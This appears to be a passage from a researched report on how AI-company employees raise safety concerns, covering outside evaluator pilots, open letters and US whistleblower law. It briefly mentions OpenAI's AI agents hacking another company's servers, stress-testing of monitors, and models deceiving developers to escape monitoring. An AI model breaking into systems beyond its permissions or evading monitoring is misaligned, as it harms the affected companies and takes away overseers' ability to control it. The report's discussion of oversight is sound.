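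It is sensible to want confirmation. Sutskever weakened his memo to OpenAI's directors by repeating second-hand claims, and an evaluator could easily make the same mistake after a few informal conversations. But this rule lets OpenAI keep an accurate statement out of a report if no document supports it. The company told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had also given protection against blind spots as a reason for outside assessments.

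The contract with Transluce goes further by sending its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee if executives don't resolve them. Directors would therefore see evidence unedited by management, and an employee whose concern appeared in the documents wouldn't have to send the directors a memo herself. This matters especially for models that OpenAI keeps for its own use, because the contract bars Transluce from publishing results about them. However, OpenAI still approves the individual assessors and decides whether to grant their later requests for access.

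The pilots are too new to have produced findings. Before they began, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such schemes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo was already complaining about access. Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so far that Apollo won't be able to determine whether the models can act against users. The complaint is at least public, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its own limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

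METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's monitors gives a little more reason for optimism. According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, the two organisations recently stress-tested those monitors together, so OpenAI has at least been willing to invite the same evaluator back.

### Fear among staff and the need for secrecy

The researchers claim that their dismissals, and how OpenAI communicated them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang put it more strongly, writing that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". All three have an obvious interest in this argument, and nobody has published a survey or other measure of how staff behaved before and after the dismissals. The claim is still plausible. By Korbak's account, a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building over work that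 he thought was his job, and his colleagues don't know which part of that work OpenAI objected to.

OpenAI has secrets to protect. Details of a model's architecture could save a rival months of work, and an investigation into how AI agents broke into another company's servers will turn up material that an attacker could use. The field is also small. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, now one of OpenAI's assessors, and Korbak used to work at Anthropic. Employees with friends and former colleagues at evaluators and rival companies can easily disclose confidential information in casual conversation. A company that could never dismiss anyone for such disclosures would probably stop giving evaluators access.

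These are good reasons for strict rules, but they don't justify leaving staff unsure what the rules are. An employee who knows that she may discuss test results with METR but not model designs can speak freely about the results. If she only knows that two colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outsiders, her safest choice is to say as little as possible about anything. OpenAI has had time to fix this, since the 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner also involved a document he had sent to outside researchers for feedback.

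The November arrangements are a narrow improvement because an approved employee now knows that she may talk to the assessors. Korbak would have been much safer with a written approval that covered what he could share. But everyone else at OpenAI has less freedom than the researchers say was normal before October, and if managers leave the employees most likely to disagree with them off the approved list, the assessors will hear a more favorable account of events.

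Employees who feel unable to talk to evaluators may talk to reporters instead. Nobody knows whether any of the insiders who spoke to Axios in November would have preferred to speak to an evaluator. OpenAI should prefer that employees go to evaluators, because an evaluator will let the company ask for redactions before publishing, which reporters usually don't allow.

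## Joint letters and commitments by employees of rival companies

An employee who talks to an evaluator or a reporter usually takes the risk alone. A joint letter spreads the risk, because a company can fire three researchers much more easily than 300. Signing with staff from rival companies also helps when employees ask their own company to turn down a contract or slow its research. Executives can reply that a competitor will go ahead anyway, but that reply is less convincing if the competitor's employees are making the same request.

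### How a joint letter works

Organisers of a joint letter first need wording that people with different views and employers can accept. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the ability to slow AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi attributes the statement's success largely to careful drafting. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. They used the word "pace" where earlier campaigns had used "pause", and they didn't spell out the worst dangers. A researcher who fears human extinction could therefore sign alongside one who mainly wants time to improve security.

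Vague wording also weakens a letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism thezvi reproduces, thought readers would take the phrase "address emerging risks" to mean problems like models escaping their test environments, while many signatories meant something far worse. A company that endorses such a text can later choose the mildest reading.

Organisers also have to check that signatories work where they say they do, or critics will dismiss the list. We Will Not Be Divided, a February 2026 letter about military AI, was open only to current employees of Google and OpenAI. The organisers confirmed that signatories qualified but let them keep their names off the public list, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). This gives signatories only partial anonymity, because the person checking may learn their names,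 and their employer may also see them if the check goes through a work email account.

Publication then shows each employee how many others share her concern. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. *We Will Not Be Divided* makes a similar point in a passage quoted by Reece (2026). It accuses the Pentagon of using each company's fear that the others will give in, and argues that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

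A joint letter is much less useful to someone with specific evidence. The engineer with the unfinished safety checks could sign a general call for better testing, but she couldn't describe her own case in it. The other signatories couldn't vouch for her account, and disclosing the details would probably breach her confidentiality agreement.

Signatories can't commit their companies to anything either. Only executives or directors can, so Mikita Balesni's cross-company work on keeping AI reasoning readable depended on their support. Even with that support, an agreement between rivals to hold back could raise antitrust problems, as Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, pointed out. Employees have some legal right to act together, at least over their working conditions.

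### A Right to Warn

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counted eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The Hill also listed Anthropic, where one of the DeepMind signatories had worked. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI.

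The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. No frontier developer is known to have adopted all four, but parts of them have since become company policy or law.

| What the signatories asked for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no loss of vested pay for such criticism | Partly met. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement terms that could deter people from raising safety concerns publicly, but Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement |
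| A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation | Partly met. California requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel, but OpenAI's policy gives employees no direct route to the board's safety committee |
| A culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets | Disputed. Hundreds of employees now sign public statements by name, but OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 have reportedly frightened some staff |
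| No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Mostly unmet. OpenAI's policy covers the press only in limited cases under EU law, and the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and Meta no marks for protecting disclosure to the press |

The companies have conceded the most on internal channels and the least on protecting public disclosure. The signatories wanted that protection for employees whom the internal channels had failed.

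The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 are the clearest binding change. The Decoder reported that Anthropic publicly supported the bill. The letter may have helped by drawing attention to the gap in existing law, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of other events. The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements had begun before the letter came out, and it gave legislators a concrete abuse to respond to. OpenAI had also just dissolved one of its most prominent safety teams, which South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* presented as part of the same controversy.

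Platformer complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless but offered few details. They had a good excuse, since they were protesting the confidentiality agreements that stopped them from giving details. Still, readers had to take the danger largely on trust, and a company can easily answer an accusation that lacks specifics by offering vague assurances.

### We Will Not Be Divided

In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Either company could have undercut Anthropic by agreeing. Employees of both asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same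 two uses.

The letter grew quickly from 223 signatures. The Decoder put the early numbers at 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. *AI For Us, Not Against Us* (2026), a public petition that reproduced the text, counted over 330. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, about half of them named. On 28 February the list had 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later reported almost a thousand. The letter was therefore mostly a protest by Google employees, although Google is also a far larger company than OpenAI.

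The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the label in court. In March, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees signed in a personal capacity a brief supporting Anthropic. Fortune (2026) called this an unusual show of solidarity, and it came while the companies' chief executives were insulting each other. Amodei had described some of Altman's public statements as "straight up lies".

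Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed the brief, according to an account in Transformer by Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind. A court brief has an advantage over an open letter because it reaches a judge who has to make a decision. But this one concerned the government's treatment of Anthropic and didn't require Google or OpenAI to refuse anything, which probably made it easier for a senior employee to sign. Turner had also tried to get Dean to take a stand against Google's own deal with the Pentagon.

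The signatories didn't get what they asked for from either company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to "all lawful use" after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Google followed in April. Its contract states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI added that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful government use. Turner, who resigned over the deal, learned about it from a group chat because Google never announced it internally.

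OpenAI gave some ground after its deal led to dissent among employees, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. That would be a binding change, but OpenAI has published only a small part of the contract, so other clauses may weaken the guarantee. The boycott may also have worried Altman more than the letter did.

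The drafters were right that employees didn't know where their counterparts at other companies stood, and the letter solved that problem. But executives made the decision, and they already knew that Anthropic had refused and could see the consequences. Once OpenAI and xAI had signed, Google could argue that it wasn't the only company to accept the terms. A united front like this is fragile because the first company to leave it gives the others an excuse to do the same. California Insider reported in June that President Trump no longer viewed Anthropic as a national security threat, but its rivals had already signed by then.

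### Project Maven and Google's weaker workforce

Google's employees had won a similar dispute eight years earlier. In 2018 the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and several resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first but then decided not to renew the contract, and they published principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

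That is the strongest result of any protest described here, because Google gave up paid work it had wanted to keep. But the employees had no way to enforce the pledge, and Google removed it from its website in February 2025.

When news of the 2026 Pentagon deal leaked, close to 600 Google employees signed another letter, asking the company to reject all classified work. They argued that Google could not otherwise be sure of avoiding harmful uses. The number of signers reached about a thousand by early May. Twenty directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, said the company had mostly encouraged employees to trust its leaders, "but it's all left very broad".

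Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, gave Fortune several reasons why employees have less power now. Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the 2018 protest, which made it harder for staff to organise. Layoffs have made them easier to replace, and technology workers were never well organised. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues hadn't heard of the deal or the letter.

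These explanations are plausible, but refusing was also riskier in 2026 than in 2018, when Google risked losing one contract. The government had just ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and Google could have faced a similar order. Even a petition with 4,000 signatures might not have persuaded it to take that risk.

Some employees have tried to unionise, which would give them a more lasting form of organisation than a petition. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that around 300 Google DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of the company's military work. By Nolan's account, an open letter was still the main form of organised opposition when the Pentagon deal became public a year later. The union drive had apparently not yet given staff much influence over such decisions.

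A union could keep negotiating after public attention faded, and its officials could speak for members who wanted to stay anonymous. But when the authorities order a British employer to recognise a union, the employer normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. A union could probably negotiate over Google's military contracts or the safety of its models only if Google agreed to it.

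### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

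Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that the signatories want a neutral, government-backed body to verify that every company is slowing down at the same time.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures: 867 with names and 267 anonymous. The table adds estimates of the share of each company's workforce, which Andrew Trask made that evening from slightly higher counts and the headcounts shown on LinkedIn.

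| Employer | Signatures in the first-day copy | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | — |

The other 18 signatures came from companies such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. thezvi noted that xAI was the most obvious absence. The shares look small partly because LinkedIn counts all employees, including salespeople and recruiters, and the list included far more than 4 percent of the best-known researchers. The total had reached 1,224 by the following day, and Willison later put it at 1,324. By October, Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signatories from OpenAI.

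OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Anthropic wrote that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more cautious, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough. Meta's position was less consistent. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg described rival labs' discourse as "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Days earlier, Meta had backed a different open letter, which promoted openly available models as the path to safety.

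The IFP, a policy think tank, tested the statement's claims and concluded that some preparatory government action was warranted, although it found less evidence about how much automated research would speed up progress or how dangerous that would be. In September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down, and other major developers backed him (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). Policymakers were still divided. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement between the labs rare but noted that other forces were still pushing them to accelerate.

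The statement isn't known to have led to any binding limit on the pace of AI research. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but it gave other reasons.

### Employee influence or an industry position

The day after the launch, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed it. It's unclear whether a letter still holds anyone to account when the people who run the companies sign it and one of the companies helps write it.

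Critics thought it didn't. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. The AI Daily Brief found this to be the most common theme among the negative responses. This is a reasonable objection to Amodei, who can change Anthropic's plans, though he would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. It makes less sense as a reply to an engineer who can stop only her own work.

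Others suspected a commercial motive. Large AI companies can afford regulation that would cripple a start-up, so they may welcome it. Trump's adviser David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking rules that protect it from competition. Amodei replied in Fortune (2026) that the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". Scott (2026) objects more broadly in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, treating the summer's two letters as rival industry positions that would both lead to the same future.

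There is also evidence that employees had views of their own, because several went further in their personal comments than either company did. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. OpenAI is unlikely to have written these comments for them. Altman didn't specify what the company had contributed, which could have been anything from suggesting a few words to removing a demand that employees wanted to make. The organisers could settle this by publishing earlier drafts.

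The proportion of anonymous signatures roughly indicates how risky people thought each letter was. Six of the 13 signatures on *A Right to Warn* were anonymous, as were about half of those on *We Will Not Be Divided* when Engadget counted, but less than a quarter of those on *Pacing the Frontier*. The letters also differed in other ways, including how many senior people signed. Employees probably felt safer signing a letter their executives had also signed. Executive support therefore makes each employee's signature weaker evidence of courage or strong conviction, and the total a less reliable measure of dissent.

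On balance, *Pacing the Frontier* is more an industry position with real support among employees than an employee protest. The executives' involvement made it more useful for lobbying, because officials in Washington no longer had to assume that the leading companies would all oppose such a plan. But the signatories asked nothing of their employers, so no company could fail to comply. To hold a company to its endorsement, employees would need to make a request they could check, such as asking it to publish its own plan for slowing down by a set date. Schulman came closest to this when he wrote that he would like the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

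A company's endorsement of a letter doesn't protect the people behind it in later disputes. Jasmine Wang, who signed the statement as an OpenAI employee, coined the term "pacing", according to her and her two colleagues. OpenAI endorsed the statement in July and dismissed her about two months later, citing the handling of sensitive information.

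## Which laws protect employees who report inside the company

A company's endorsement or written policy gives a dismissed employee little to rely on in court, so she usually needs a statute. The United States has no single whistleblower law (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). An AI employee's legal protection depends on where she works, whether her company has sold securities to the public, what she reported and whom she told.

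### What an employee has to prove

A retaliation claim usually has six parts, and it usually fails if any one is missing. The employee must belong to a group the law covers. She must have reported a problem the law covers, such as a crime or a danger to the public, to a recipient the law recognises, and she must have reasonably believed what she reported. She must also show that the report led to the harm she suffered, and the court must be able to offer a remedy.

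An employee's belief can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, describe the test as whether a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the same thing in her circumstances. An engineer who has seen an empty test log is in a much better position to meet that test than one who heard about it secondhand.

Managers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for complaining, so several American laws split proof of causation into two steps. The employee must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the employer's action against her. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a case under one of these laws, the US Supreme Court held that the employee doesn't also have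 to prove that her employer meant to retaliate.

Remedies are a particular problem at AI companies because so much pay comes in shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. A court that counted only salary would ignore roughly $245,000 to $317,000 for each lost year. Ganz and Koch think employees could probably recover lost equity, but existing statutes don't explicitly cover it. Foreign employees have a more urgent worry, since they can lose their visas if they lose their jobs and may have to leave the country before a court hears the case.

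### California's SB 53

The most specific American protection in force is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including revenue from affiliated companies.

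LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. Other companies have probably qualified since. But developers don't always disclose how much computing power they use, so employees may not know whether their company qualifies.

SB 53 gives its fullest protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include a theft of model weights that causes injury or loss, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. No one yet knows how far the definition reaches. LawAI notes that a court could include a large share of the staff, since anyone in information security arguably manages the risk of theft, or only the few people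 who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI guesses that most employees in safety-related work are covered.

An engineer on a product team who comes across evidence of faked safety tests may therefore fall outside the definition. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law also leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to probe models for flaws, and the staff of outside evaluators.

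A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

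Many serious concerns don't meet this definition. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of vulnerable people to harm themselves, one at a time, would not count because there would be no single incident, and a huge cyberattack would not count if a human hacker directed it. The OpenAI employees who wanted to warn the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting could not have used this part of the law, because the danger came from the user and not from a model acting alone.

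The engineer will often do better to report a breach of SB 53 itself. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. So an employee who knows that her company skipped a test promised in its framework can report that without estimating how many people might die.

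A few months before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagined a company that released a model capable of devastating cyberattacks and misrepresented the results of its safety tests. They doubted that an employee who told the government, and lost her job for it, would have had any legal recourse. In California she would now have a good case against a company covered by SB 53, because the false statement would be a violation. But the law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because employees have fewer broken promises to report when a company promises less.

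### The anonymous channel and what it guarantees

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report problems covered by the law anonymously inside the company. The developer must also update the reporter every month on the investigation and its response. OpenAI's policy promises someone who raises a safety concern only a notice when the review has ended, so an employee whose concern falls under SB 53 is legally entitled to more than the policy offers.

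The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any the reporter has accused. This partly makes up for the lack of a direct route to the board at companies like OpenAI. But quarterly sharing is too slow for a release planned for next week, and SB 53 doesn't require the directors to act on what they read.

The word "reasonable" leaves companies a lot of freedom in how they run the channel. LawAI points out that a company could put its own lawyers in charge of it, and that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but the ban on retaliation covers her only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. An employee who sincerely reports a weak suspicion could therefore use the channel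 properly, have her identity exposed, and not be protected by this part of the law.

SB 53 uses the two-step test of causation. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating before the case ends. When deciding whether to do so, it must consider how the retaliation might frighten other employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. For an employee on a work visa, such an order could matter more than any later payment because it might keep her in her job. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

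The fines are unlikely to worry a large developer. LawAI notes that California's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is 0.002 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. A lawsuit for lost pay and equity, and the documents it could expose, would be a much greater threat.

Companies must also tell covered employees about these rights, through notices at work or in writing every year. That could help employees who don't know about reporting systems, a problem AIWI found in its interviews. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised annual information about the reports that covered employees send to the state. This information won't include complaints that stay within a company, but it should give outsiders their first official figures on how often people use the law.

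### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry, including those who don't count as covered employees under SB 53. It covers reports of suspected legal violations to a government agency, to a person with authority over the employee, or to another employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The product engineer who finds the faked tests can use this law because she would be reporting a suspected violation of SB 53, but it wouldn't protect her if she could only point to a danger and not to a suspected legal violation.

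The general law is stronger than SB 53 in some ways. Safety researchers report problems as part of their jobs, and Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that a researcher who did so was only doing her job and was therefore not a whistleblower. Section 1102.5 rules out that argument because it protects reports even when making them is part of the employee's duties. SB 53's section has no such wording, even though the law was written for people whose duty is to assess risk. Employees covered by SB 53 can still rely on the general law if they report a violation, but not if they report only a catastrophic danger.

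In 2023, California's Supreme Court extended the general law to protect employees who report a violation to someone who already knows about it. This helps employees at AI companies, where the manager who hears the complaint may well have approved the decision behind it. The law also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, so an engineer could refuse to sign a safety report she knew to be false.

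Since 2024, California courts have presumed retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut the presumption. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Timing alone would not trigger the presumption for someone in her position. She would also need to have reported what she reasonably believed was a legal violation, rather than just argued that the product was unwise.

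### Federal laws on fraud and government contracts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of companies with publicly registered securities, and many employees of their contractors, if they report suspected shareholder fraud, certain other kinds of fraud, or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. They can report to a supervisor or to anyone else in the company who has the authority to investigate. The act covers employees at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. At a developer that began as a private company, coverage depends on whether that company or a parent company has registered its securities.

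Sarbanes-Oxley covers a safety complaint only if it is also a complaint about fraud or violations of securities rules. If a listed company tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities, an engineer who reports that it skipped the tests may be protected. Mentioning investors in her report would help, because a memo that discusses only the model may not show that she suspected fraud. If the company retaliates, she has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. If the department takes longer than 180 days to decide, she can go to federal court. She can win her job back, lost pay and other damages.

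The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers stronger protection, but only to employees who have reported to the SEC. They can go straight to court, usually have six years to do so, and can win double back pay. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre company Digital Realty, lost his job after telling senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC, and he missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank didn't protect him, because Congress had defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the agency.

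This works against companies that want to hear about problems first. An employee who reports only to her managers is protected by just the weaker law, while one who writes to the SEC before telling them is protected by both. Most people who win SEC rewards had already reported internally, so many of them risked having only the weaker protection, probably without knowing it.

Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that a Justice Department programme begun in 2024 rewards individuals only for information the department doesn't already have. A company can generally expect to avoid prosecution if, among other conditions, it reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint. After an employee tells her manager about a possible crime, she and the company may therefore both have reason to report it to the department first. The Justice Department and the SEC have both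 become less attractive to whistleblowers, however. The SEC's rewards fell steeply to $60 million in its 2025 financial year, and by March 2026 its current leadership had brought only one AI-related fraud case.

Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code is less familiar than either of these laws but may help more AI employees. It forbids defence contractors from punishing employees for reporting, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers reports to managers and other employees whose job includes investigating or addressing misconduct. A similar law applies to most other federal contractors. OpenAI, Google and xAI have made deals with the Pentagon, so some of their employees may already have a right to report dangers that aren't illegal.

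This protection is uncertain, because no AI employee is known to have tested it. The employer would probably argue that the danger must relate to the government contract, although the text doesn't expressly require that. The law also may not cover some Pentagon technology deals, which use special agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules. The Senate passed a bill in May 2026 to cover cases in which a federal official orders the reprisal, according to the record reproduced by congress.wiki (2026). Newsroom America noted that the bill was on the House's list of business for 30 November.

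### Protection for acting together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It covers two researchers who jointly ask their manager to stop punishing people for raising concerns, as well as one who speaks for the group. The Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that employees may also support workers at other companies, which is relevant to joint letters signed by employees of different companies.

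The act excludes supervisors, and it defines them broadly as anyone who can use independent judgment on the employer's behalf to hire, discipline, reward or assign work to others, or to effectively recommend such decisions. Whether a researcher with "lead" in her title is a supervisor depends on her actual authority. Courts also exclude managers who make company policy. The act therefore probably didn't protect the directors and vice presidents who openly signed the 2026 letter against Google's classified military work, though they were its most influential signatories.

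The subject of a complaint limits the act's protection even more. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board ruled against nurses who had called a state hotline about dangerous heat in a nursing home, because they had complained about the residents' conditions and not their own. An employer could make a similar argument about engineers who fear what a model will do to the public. The act fits *A Right to Warn*'s demands about retaliation and agreements not to criticise the company far better than *Pacing the Frontier*'s call for a way to slow AI research.

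Employees can sometimes connect a safety concern to their working conditions. If managers demand that a safety team finish a month of tests in three days, the team can complain about the workload and explain what it might miss. But an employee who publicly attacks her company's product without linking the attack to a workplace dispute can lose protection because the attack is considered disloyal. An employee can't bring the case herself. She has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, whose lawyers decide whether to pursue it. The usual remedy is reinstatement with back pay.

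### The federal bill and other state laws

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would close the most important gap in federal law by protecting reports of any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and applies however the model would cause the harm. It also covers contractors and former employees.

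The bill would protect reports to a supervisor, or to anyone else working for the employer whom the employee reasonably believes can investigate or address the problem. It would also protect reports to regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress. An employee would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not made a final decision after 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back and double back pay. Her employer could not use a contract to take these rights away.

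The bill separately covers security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo at OpenAI. If the bill had been law then, he would have had a serious claim over the warning he says he received for sending the memo to the board, provided a court accepted that directors "work for" the company. OpenAI could still have argued that it dismissed him for leaking.

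The bill is not law. In 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still showed it in the Senate committee that had received it on the day Grassley introduced it. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of that defence bill. Its announcement doesn't mention the amendment, and describes the text as a product of the version the committee approved in June and the version the House passed in July. This suggests that the amendment, which needed a vote of the full Senate, was left out. But negotiators can add provisions without such a vote, so they may still have included it.

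Congress also has a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which contains its own whistleblower protections. In October 2026, members of both parties proposed protecting people who disclose wrongdoing at workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). Those workplaces presumably include most AI companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that none of the three main bills on frontier AI before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws, so California's protections would probably survive if one of them passed.

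New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but their general whistleblower laws may matter more to someone reporting a danger inside a company. New York's general law covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors who tell a supervisor about a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that a threat of significant harm to a single person can be enough. An employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. Illinois rewrote its general law along similar lines, effective January 2025.

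An engineer in OpenAI's New York office may be freer to report a danger that breaks no law than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

### The European Union and Britain

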